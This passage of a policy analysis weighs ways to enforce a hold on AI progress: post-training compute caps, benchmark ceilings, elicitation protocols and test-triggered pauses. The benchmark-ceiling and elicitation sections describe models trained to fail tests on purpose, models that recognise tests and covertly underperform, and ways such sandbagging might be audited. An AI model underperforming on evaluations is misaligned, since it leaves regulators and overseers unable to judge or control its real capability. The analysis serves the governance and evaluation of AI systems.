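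Two studies suggest that the base still matters. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that a model's accuracy at predicting text after pretraining strongly predicts its performance after reinforcement learning, especially in large runs. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size for reinforcement learning depends predictably on the compute budget. A developer who must keep the same base cannot adjust its size, which should make very large runs less efficient.

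Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that developers need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match what 100 times more inference compute provides. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that this estimate rests on little data and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. If Ord is right, a cap on post-training would prevent less creep than it seems to, because developers could get similar gains by giving a fixed model more inference compute.

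OpenAI's record suggests that a developer can keep improving models from the same base for a long time. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o, and post-training alone drove 18 months of progress. Epoch AI thinks o3 may have started from the newer GPT-4.1 instead, which would shorten the period of progress from a single base.

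Smaller companies have since extended the method to software work, where R1 gained little. In 2026 Cognition retrained the base of its coding model SWE-1.5 to make SWE-1.6, after improving its systems to allow a hundred times more compute. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new model scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro and ran at the same speed. Cursor made two successive coding models from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The later one, Composer 2.5, ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. But in *Composer 2.5*, Cursor also announces a much larger model trained from scratch with ten times the total compute, and says it expects a major leap. Cursor evidently expects to gain more from a new base than from retraining the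 old one again.

Post-training's share of compute has grown too, though leading companies publish little about it. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. In 2025 Epoch AI expected that if reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs by about 2026. Epoch expected it to then grow only as fast as total training compute, around fourfold a year. A hold that does not limit post-training could therefore leave out a large part of frontier training.

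### What the cap has to count

A limit on each run doesn't cap total training compute, and developers increasingly train in many small runs. Cursor collects data from people using its coding model, retrains the model and releases a new version every five hours, according to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. At that pace, a developer would do about 1,750 runs a year. If each used 10²¹ FLOP, every run would be far below the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval, but the yearly total would be about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

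A running total closes this gap but requires a record of which earlier models each model came from. Developers can train several copies of a base separately and then merge their weights, so the merged model's total should include the training of every copy. Because the total never falls, a developer that had used up its allowance in a long hold could not correct a fault discovered later unless the regulator granted a new allowance each year.

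DeepSeek trained the final R1 model by starting again from V3-Base, so R1 doesn't contain the weights from the R1-Zero run, but it was trained on example text from that run. A count that followed only the weights would leave out 101,000 of the 147,000 chip hours behind R1. The rule should therefore include any run whose outputs the developer used as training data.

It also matters whether generating data counts toward the cap. In Epoch AI's formula for R1-Zero, generating answers accounts for half the compute and updating the weights for the other half. If only weight updates count, a developer can have the model generate millions of answers as ordinary inference, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on those. Based on DeepSeek's published token counts, its fine-tuning on 800,000 examples took only 2 to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which the MIRI draft would allow without approval.

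Counting the generated data would be hard to enforce, because chips generate it the same way they answer users. Inspectors might have more success looking for the connection between generation and training. In the system used by Khatri and colleagues, some chips write answers while others train, and the training chips send new weights to the writing chips after each update. Chips that only serve users don't need a constant stream of new weights. A developer could still save the answers and train on them weeks later, so inspectors would also need to know where the training data came from.

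Some important training runs are too small for any practical compute cap to catch. Microsoft fine-tuned its small model Phi-4 on reasoning that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote, then applied reinforcement learning that took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100 chips could do that second stage in about 40 minutes, by the MIRI draft's figures. The fine-tuning examples already contained the results of OpenAI's training, which took much more compute.

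*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) recommends that the United States count fine-tuning towards its compute threshold only above 15% of the original training compute, on the grounds that fine-tuning improves performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, at roughly that level. R1 is a strong counterexample, since its post-training used far less than 15% and doubled V3's score on AIME. The paper also suggests that regulators allow for up to a tenfold reduction in compute when a developer builds on an existing model. Even multiplied by ten, the compute used to fine-tune on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would fall within a 10²³ limit.

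For closed frontier models, a better rule might be to review the training data for every run, however small. Few companies hold those weights, so the number of sites to inspect would be manageable. The rule would not work for openly released models, which anyone can retrain in private.

The rule also has to cover training that companies do not call post-training. Cursor gave its base model more pretraining on code before reinforcement learning, and Cursor's *Composer 2 technical report* finds that this improved the resulting agent. A pretraining cap that applied only to new models would miss this step, and so would a post-training cap that covered only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by treating any later training of an existing model as post-training.

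### Safety training under the cap

Like a freeze on weights, a strict cap on post-training would limit safety work, such as teaching models to refuse dangerous requests. Exempting safety training would be difficult because, as R1 illustrates, it is hard to separate from other training.

In R1's last round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek combined rewards for correct reasoning with rewards for helpfulness and safety. The safety reward came from a separate model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. During this round, R1's rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, rose from 1,746 to 2,029. An inspector who exempted the run because it included safety training would also have permitted this gain. Excluding programming problems from exempt runs would help, but some safety training itself makes a model more useful, such as training it not to hide its mistakes,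 which also makes it a better researcher.

A uniform cap avoids these judgements and can still allow basic safety training. DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because training longer with them taught the model to exploit flaws in the reward instead of improving. If the answers averaged 8,000 tokens, those 400 steps took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, well under a limit of 10²². The weakness of that limit is that it would also allow Phi-4's reasoning training.

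The uniform cap becomes a larger problem as the hold goes on, because researchers need more runs to repair new faults and test new methods. The exceptions in Scher and colleagues' treaty include safety evaluations but do not mention safety training, so each request for a safety training run would depend on the director-general's judgement and could face an American or Chinese veto.

For a hold of a few months, a uniform cap seems better. Developers could repair known faults beforehand and use filters for the rest, and inspectors would have a simple rule to enforce. A hold that lasts for years and relies on AI systems for alignment research needs an exemption, but the exemption should depend on what the training does as well as its stated purpose. Inspectors could review the data in advance, test the model before and after training, and require the developer to restore the old weights if the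 model's general capabilities had risen. Some useful training would pass. For example, when DeepSeek rewarded a smaller model for reasoning in one language, its answers became easier to read and its programming score fell slightly.

Experiments could have a looser rule than repairs. Researchers might train copies of a frontier model in a secure facility, study them and then delete them, without using them for any other work. This would let researchers test alignment methods that also increase capability, but somebody could steal a copy or secretly use it to improve other models. Repairs to models in general use would still have to pass the before-and-after tests, which only work if testers can find what a model has learned.

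## Benchmark ceilings: what the record of test scores shows

Regulators who have to test models anyway could limit test scores instead of restricting training. Under a benchmark ceiling, no model may score above a stated level on a stated test or index. A ceiling on a single test might forbid scores above 50% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while a ceiling on an index limits one number calculated from many tests. In both cases, developers may use any training method and any amount of compute, as long as the score does not exceed the ceiling.

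A benchmark ceiling covers several routes to higher capability that a cap on compute misses. Better data, distillation from a stronger model and many small training runs all count once they raise the score. The ceiling also leaves plenty of room for research labour, because companies can run as many copies of a model as their chips allow and keep making models at the ceiling cheaper and faster. Whether it holds capability in place depends on how well the score tracks capability.

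### How one index combines many tests

The most obvious candidate for a combined ceiling is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues to 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

*C* is the model's capability, which is its index score. *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *α* is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. When *C* equals *D*, the model should score 50%. A program estimates all three quantities together from the recorded test scores, so a test gets a high difficulty if models that do well on other tests score poorly on it. This can place two models on the same scale even if they took different tests.

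WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch AI's index. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, where scores rise faster with capability. The scale has no maximum, and its numbers are arbitrary, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

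### When a ceiling of 160 would have been crossed

Suppose that in December 2025 governments had set a ceiling of 160. The best model then was GPT-5.2 Pro, at 155.1. According to Epoch AI, the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the ceiling would have left room for a little over four months of progress. GPT-5.5 Pro passed 160 on 23 April 2026, with a score of 161.7.

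That date is based on the central estimate alone. Epoch AI also gives a 90% interval for each score, usually about three points on either side for recent frontier models, and the law would have to specify how to treat that interval.

| What counts as a breach | First model in breach | Its 90% interval | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any part of the interval is above 160 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 156.1 to 161.2 | 5 March 2026 |
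| The central estimate is above 160 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.0 to 164.9 | 23 April 2026 |
| The whole interval is above 160 | None by mid-August 2026 | | |

The choice of rule moves the date by more than five months. Four models had central estimates above 160 by mid-August, and the most lenient rule would have allowed all of them. The strictest rule would have banned GPT-5.4 Pro, which was probably below the line. A regulator mainly worried about catastrophe should prefer the strictest rule, but companies could fairly complain that it could ban models that are probably below the line.

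Under a ceiling of 160, weaker and cheaper models could still have improved legally. DeepSeek's best model rose from 146.5 in December 2025 to 155.2 in August 2026. Google's cheaper line, the Flash series, rose from 151.7 to 157.1, overtaking the best model of the previous December. These gains would have added a great deal of research labour near the permitted level.

Frontier models tend to overshoot a ceiling instead of stopping at it. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 166 in September 2026. If governments had then set a ceiling of 170, the trend would have reached it around New Year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November. The first model to pass 170 was thus already more than three months of normal progress beyond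 it. To avoid this, developers would have to test models repeatedly during training and leave a wide buffer below the ceiling.

A model's score can also change even if the model stays the same. Astra's score rose from 166 in September to 169 in November. In that time, Epoch AI changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. Scores also shift as new test results come in. Under a ceiling of 168, Astra would have gone from legal to illegal by November.

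Governments could avoid some of this by using a named model as the limit. The new method estimates how likely one model is to be more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance for Claude Fable 5.1. A law could ban any model with more than a 50% chance of being more capable than the named model, and rescaling the index would not change the limit.

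Whether a capability limit bans a model can depend on the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Astra at 61 on a rival to Epoch AI's index, level with OpenAI's previous model and five points below Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 were the limit, Astra would almost certainly be banned under Epoch AI's index but comfortably allowed under the rival one. Epoch AI's 99% figure accounts for noise in the results it uses, but a different set of tests can reverse the ranking.

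### Tests that run out

A single test is easier to understand than an index, but it may stop being useful before the hold ends. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, launched in July 2025 with a best score of about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved 6 of the 48 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026 Astra reached 97.6% and solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, according to henry's (2026) article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. Just 14 months after its launch, the test had almost no room left to measure further progress.

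A ceiling near the top of a test stops working because, under the equation above, scores there barely rise as models improve. On ARC-AGI, a model that improves from 138.4 to 152.4 on the index, a year's progress at the recent pace, should go from 19% to 81%. The same gain from 160 to 174 should raise the score only from 95.5% to 99.8%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide.

An Epoch AI review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems across all tiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June revision corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If all 19 had been unsolvable as written, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 60% on the original Tier 4 test, so a legal ceiling of 70% would have permitted any model.

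Test makers can write harder tests. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026, which AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. But nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is, so a regulator could not say what level of ability a score limit of 20% would represent. Published solutions would also make the problems easier for later models.

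A combined index lasts longer because its managers can add new tests as models approach the maximum score on old ones, but it still depends on a steady supply of new tests. Epoch AI gives a model a score only if at least four of its test results fall between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on nearly everything would have no index score, and therefore no clear legal status, until somebody produced harder tests.

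### Uneven ability

A model can stay under a general ceiling while becoming much better at one dangerous activity. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on the index despite being very capable in their own field. A company could build separate specialists for hacking, mathematics and AI research, each below the ceiling, and send each task to the right one. The limit would therefore have to cover systems of models as well as single models.

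*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a deeper problem with using one number. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single scale can reproduce both rankings, so the paper uses four.

The general index, for example, contains almost no cybersecurity tests, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, so a large gain in hacking ability could barely affect it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests into a separate index. On that index, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Many people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because both scored close to the maximum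 on several older tests.

Separate ceilings for dangerous fields would catch such a jump. Companies already set thresholds for cyber risk in their safety policies, though Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that setting and evaluating them is challenging. A field index has fewer tests, so it is noisier and reaches its maximum sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI named ExploitBench, which asks models to attack 41 known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine, as one of the new tests that still had room for higher scores. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on it.

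Some dangerous abilities have no usable test. Epoch AI found no public test that still left room for higher scores in finding unknown flaws in source code, as opposed to exploiting known ones. In May 2026, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, so the count did not measure how much better the models were.

A separate ceiling on AI R&D would target the ability most likely to end a hold early. Like the breakout-time proposal, it would also restrict the research labour the hold is supposed to provide, because alignment research needs the same skills. A cyber ceiling would hinder alignment research less, although programming and hacking skills overlap. The most sensible combination is probably a strict ceiling on cyber operations, a general index as a backstop, and AI R&D tests to decide how closely to watch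 a model.

### When a score becomes a legal limit

Companies currently want high scores. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular tests and publish only flattering results, which is partly why it runs its own tests. A legal ceiling would give companies a reason to seek low scores instead. They could test with poor instructions or a small budget, skip the tests on which a model does best, or train the model to fail on purpose. Even when a company tests honestly, the score depends on the setup. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in OpenAI's report and 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard setup.

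Companies could also comply honestly with the hold while improving abilities the tests miss. Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks at Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, though two of them lead Epoch AI's index. A developer could close much of that gap while its model's index score barely moved. Alignment researchers would get better assistants, and the hold would have allowed a lot of capability creep.

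The AI Futures Project, which would use the index mainly to adjust other limits, recommends private tests and outside evaluators with access to companies' internal models. FrontierMath shows how private questions help. OpenAI paid for the test and can see 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI keeps the other 20 private. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved 5 of the 20 hidden problems and 3 of the 28 that OpenAI could see, so there was no sign that access had inflated its score. Under a ceiling, evaluators could check whether a model does suspiciously badly on the questions its developer can see.

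This would not catch a model that had learned to do badly on a whole subject whenever it noticed it was being tested. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance by training the model on the relevant tasks and by having AI auditors search the company's research records for signs that it had taught the model to fail. Both checks require far more access than a public leaderboard has. Private tests should make cheating harder and riskier if auditors have that access, but otherwise a ceiling mostly limits what companies choose to report.

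The people who run the tests would come under pressure too. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind Epoch AI's index, and some DeepMind researchers co-wrote it, though Epoch AI owns and runs the index independently. Such arrangements are reasonable for research, but the regulator needs testers who do not rely on money from a company at the limit, because a one-point revision is worth 26 days of progress to that company.

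### Task length as an alternative scale

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A ceiling of one working day is easier for a legislator to picture than 160 points on an index. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that METR's measure is more focused on coding, which may be an advantage for predicting when AI will speed up its own development. That focus is a disadvantage for limiting biological or persuasive abilities.

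When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that relationship still held, a gain of 14 points a year would make the horizon about seven times longer each year. The same progress therefore looks linear on the index and exponential on the time horizon. *General capability* argues that the two curves differ only in their vertical axis and that neither really measures capability. A regulator who leaves five points of slack in an index ceiling might let models take on jobs twice as long.

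A time horizon has no maximum either, but METR can measure it only with tasks long enough for models to fail. If the horizon grows sevenfold a year, a one-day horizon becomes seven working days after one year and almost ten working weeks after two. Someone must design tasks that long and measure how long skilled people take to do them, which could mean paying each person for months.

Evaluators will therefore tend to have few tasks near the limit. Suppose there are ten, and the law bans any model that completes at least half of them. A model with a true success rate of 40% should be legal, but on a single attempt at each task it would complete five or more about 37% of the time. Repeating the attempts would reduce the role of luck, but the result would still depend heavily on which ten tasks the evaluators chose.

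## Measured elicited capability: studies of how testers draw out ability

A score depends on how testers run a model as well as on the tasks they choose. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Under a ceiling of 80%, the model would have been legal only if testers had used the standard setup.

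The two setups differ mainly in what the model retains. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long histories. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gained even more from an adapted setup, rising from 49.8% to 97.5%.

The setup can also change which model scores higher. With the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%. In ARC Prize's main list of results, Astra leads by 100% to 97.7%. A ceiling of 75% on the standard setup would have banned Fable and allowed Astra.

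A ceiling on elicited capability limits the best performance that competent testers can get, so it should use the 100% figure. That figure is also closer to what alignment researchers would get from the model during a hold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ChatGPT and the company's coding agent, Codex, already use both memory features. The 70.3% figure is better for comparing companies' models under identical conditions, so ARC Prize now publishes both figures.

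### What the definition has to state

"Best performance" means little until the law specifies the test conditions, and even the budget is hard to specify. ARC Prize ran the September 2026 version of GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With the standard setup, the runs cost between $26,098 and $49,791, and the cheapest scored highest, at 62.7%. With the adapted setup, they cost between $17,332 and $23,457, and all scored at least 96.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapted setup with reasoning switched off beat the standard one at maximum reasoning.

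A budget of $20,000 would have allowed four of the adapted runs and none of the standard ones. In June 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. If a law had copied that limit, three months later Astra would have had no valid score.

More inference compute doesn't help equally on every test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes tests in which models got more tokens, summaries of long histories and repeated chances to submit an answer. Scores on HealthBench, a medical test, rose only weakly. The models may have lacked the knowledge, the AI judge may have failed to recognise better answers, or the scaffold may have been a poor fit for the test. The paper calls its results a conservative lower bound because the tests used one simple scaffold and no methods that search through many partial solutions. It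 also cites earlier work by METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, as evidence that a purpose-built scaffold can substantially change a score.

The law also has to specify which scaffolds testers must try. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five leading open-source scaffolds on the same 300 software faults, all using GPT-4o. The best one fixed 147 faults, or 49%, and the other four fixed between 102 and 119. They often succeeded on different faults, so 184 faults, or 61%, were fixed by at least one scaffold, but only 52 were fixed by all five.

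GPT-4o would have stayed within a 55% ceiling under each of these scaffolds. But a company that ran all five and could recognise a correct repair would have had a system above the ceiling. The definition therefore needs to cover combinations of setups, the number of attempts, and whether testers may use a checker to choose among the attempts.

Adding tools can also lower a score. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), models had to write missing functions for Django, a large web framework. One coding model needed 75 steps with an agent scaffold to match its score without one, and with ten steps it scored lower. A protocol that prescribes one elaborate scaffold for everything would understate some abilities, so competent testers should also try the plain model.

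Safeguards can also hide a model's ability from testers. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) compares models on questions about dangerous chemistry. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o showed similar knowledge, answering 70 to 75% correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15%. A tester who counted refusals as failures would have concluded that o1 was far less capable. A hold needs scores for the version without safeguards, because the developer has that version and a thief might obtain it. Outside testers usually can't use that version, so the law would have to require companies to give them access.

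Whether testers may fine-tune a model should depend on what else the hold allows. If developers may keep retraining their models, testers should fine-tune too, since DeepSeek's R1 showed how much ability a small amount of retraining can add. If the hold also freezes weights and the model is closed, fine-tuning would measure an ability that nobody could legally use. Testers should fine-tune openly released models whether or not the hold freezes weights, because anyone can fine-tune them.

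Company safety policies offer a partial precedent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates one company's rules for elicitation at 75%. The rules include fine-tuning, teams of agents and better tools, and match the resources to those of people who might misuse the model. The paper criticises the framework for leaving those resources vague and suggests it could specify the compute for fine-tuning.

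Giving testers the same skills and resources as likely attackers makes sense for misuse by outsiders, but it is too lenient for a hold. The developer is best placed to push its own model past the ceiling, because it has thousands of chips and the engineers who know the model best. No regulator could match that on every test, but one could require the developer to hand over its best internal scaffold and the settings it uses for its own research, and make those the minimum standard for testing.

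### When testers get better

Suppose that in July 2026 governments had set a ceiling of 50% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 came out that month and scored 30.16%. Later that year Strands Agents, which develops an open-source scaffold, reported a score of 99.95% with the same model. Without any retraining, Opus 5's score would have gone from about 20 points below the ceiling to about 50 points above it.

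OpenAI had found the same problem with its own model that July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC Prize's main test, although it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's engineers read the records and found that the standard software threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. As a result, the model had to work out each game repeatedly. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth.

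In these cases, a model's measured capability rises because testers have found better ways to use it. The table shows how much the setup mattered in several comparisons. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet figures come from a forecasting study described in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). The GPT-4o, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro figures come from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent scaffolds.

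| Model | Test | Weaker setup | Stronger setup | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Software repairs | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Software repairs | 33.0% | 62.2% | 29.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software repairs | 77.6% | 80.9% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software repairs | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% | 99.95% | 69.8 |
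| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* hypothesizes that elicitation matters less for more capable models. The software results fit this, with the newer Claude and Gemini models gaining only a few points from the better setup, but much stronger models gained 25 points or more on ARC-AGI-3. This is likely because engineers had spent years improving scaffolds for software repairs by the time of Opus 4.5, so even the weaker setup was good. ARC-AGI-3 was only months old. If so, better scaffolds will change measured capability most on new tests, and a long hold needs a steady supply of new tests.

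METR treats its time horizons as lower bounds that better elicitation could raise. It spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less effort on the rest. Published research is a poor substitute for such work. An audit of 4,766 papers by Gringras and Salahshoor, which *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites, found that the median paper's evidence was 10.85 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index at the time of testing, or about nine months at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

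Exempting a model once it has passed would protect a company from being punished for an outsider's discovery, but it would hold new models to a stricter standard than old ones. A new model tested with the latest scaffold could be banned, while a stronger old model stayed in use because it had passed a weaker test. The old model's users would also have the new scaffold, so it would bring a real increase in what AI systems can do, even though it looks like a correction to the measurement.

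### Three ways to steady the yardstick

The simplest solution is to keep the same test protocol for the whole hold. Testers would use the same scaffold, budget and number of attempts every year, so an unchanged model would keep roughly the same score. ARC Prize gave a similar reason for its standard setup. The Decoder reports that, in response to OpenAI's results, ARC Prize said that avoiding provider-specific settings ensures fair comparisons.

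A fixed protocol gives companies certainty, but its results become less informative about the real frontier as time passes. Developers could legally improve everything outside the protocol, and they could even train a model to depend on features the official test lacks. The choice of protocol can also favour one company from the start. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked useful features.

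Another repair is to retest an old reference model alongside each new one, with the same methods and effort, and limit how much higher the new model can score. If a better scaffold raises both scores equally, the difference stays the same. Regulators could use GPT-6 Astra as the reference and allow successors to score up to 5 points more. They would then ban GPT-6.2 Astra under the standard setup, where it scored 7.6 points more, but allow it under the adapted setup, where the difference was only 0.1 points because both models were at the top of the scale. The comparison works only on tests where both models still fail often enough to show a difference.

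It also requires equal effort. If testers spend three weeks tuning a scaffold for the new model and give the reference model last year's, they will exaggerate the difference. Chance matters more too, because both scores are uncertain. On 100 tasks with a success rate near 50%, each score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of

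√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 points,

which is more than the 5 points the rule allows. Giving both models the same tasks helps, since hard tasks tend to be hard for both, but the regulator would still need several hundred tasks to enforce such a narrow limit.

The main weakness of comparing a new model with a reference model is that the comparison misses gains they share. Suppose better scaffolds raise the reference from 40% to 60% and the new model from 43% to 63%. The difference stays at 3 points, so developers still comply, although both systems can now do much more. The rule would limit gains from training but not from scaffolds.

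Regulators could instead leave a safety margin. If they want no system to exceed a score *L* under any realistic setup, they would allow only models that score below *L* − *m* on the official test, where *m* covers the ability testers may have missed. Measured capability is a lower bound because models may recognise tests or hold back, a concern Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026).

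The margin *m* is hard to choose. For software repairs, 5 points would have covered the differences between setups for Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For ARC-AGI-3, 30 points would have been too few. With that margin and *L* at 80%, Gemini 4 Argon would have passed the standard test with 49.8%, just under the limit of 50%, and then scored 97.5% with the adapted setup. A margin large enough to prevent this would exclude many of the models that alignment researchers most want to use.

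The margin can be smaller if testers start from the best known setup instead of a deliberately plain one. For a hold of a few months, fixing that setup and leaving a modest margin seems sufficient, because methods have little time to improve. For a hold of several years, it is better to judge new models against a reference model. Regulators would also need to retest the reference model every few months with the latest methods and set a second limit on its absolute score. If the reference model crossed that limit, they would have to restrict the scaffolds or compute available to everyone, because banning new models would no longer help.

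### Measuring a model before it is finished

Testers can find a breach only after the developer has trained the model, and by then somebody could steal it or use it in secret.

The usual proposal for catching a model that crosses a capability ceiling during training is to test checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save along the way. Suppose a 90-day run raises a model's index score by 9 points, at a steady 0.1 points a day. The developer saves a checkpoint every 10 days, and testers need 21 days to examine each one. If the model crosses the ceiling just after a checkpoint, 10 days pass before the next one and another 21 before the result. If training continues during the test, the model is by then 3.1 points over the ceiling.

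Pausing the run during each test would reduce the excess to 1 point, but nine tests would add 189 days to a 90-day run. It would be better to run quick automatic tests on every checkpoint and full tests only as the model approaches the ceiling. Testers could also reuse most of their scaffold from one checkpoint to the next. The permitted level would still need a buffer for whatever the model gains between tests, in addition to the margin for missed ability.

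The assumption of steady progress is least realistic when developers move from pretraining to post-training. R1-Zero, for example, gained most of its skill at competition mathematics after pretraining, so tests of a raw pretrained checkpoint would have missed that gain. To anticipate such a gain, testers would have to give some checkpoints a trial round of post-training, which takes time and produces the model the ceiling is meant to prevent. The trial copy would need strict security, and the testers would have to delete it afterwards.

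*Coordinated Pausing* raises the related concern that some tests for dangerous capabilities resemble gain-of-function research, in which scientists deliberately make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. A careless tester could add to the risk by drawing out the behaviour the test was supposed to detect.

### A pause triggered by a test result

In that paper, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI turn test results into a rule for when to stop. Their 2023 scheme has five steps:

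1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and does the same with similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and also stop work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safety measures.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold.

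The pause covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as large training runs. Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether developers should stop doing the research itself. They suggest setting a higher threshold for resuming than for stopping, so that a model has to pass harder and more varied tests before work restarts.

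This scheme stops development only when a test gives a reason to, which could make it easier to accept than a hold with a fixed starting date. In an expert survey that the paper cites, 93% of 51 respondents thought AI laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The scheme's weakness as a hold is that models can keep improving in every respect until one fails a test. Developers would also need a shared definition of a "similar" model, which the paper leaves to future research.

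Better elicitation would cause particular trouble here, because a failed test affects the whole industry. If an outside team found a scaffold that made an old model fail, every developer with a similar model might have to stop training and restrict access, even though no company had built anything new. This could be right for safety, since the danger is real however testers discover it. But it would also take AI workers away from alignment research just when researchers had learned how to get more out of them.

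The scheme leaves some room for safety work. During the investigation, developers may fine-tune the failed model only to make it safer. An auditor would need a way to distinguish this from other fine-tuning, as under a cap on post-training. Alaga and Schuett also cite advice from Shevlane and colleagues that developers should plan in advance how to use the computers that a pause leaves idle. Under a hold, developers could use these computers to run more copies of permitted models for alignment research.

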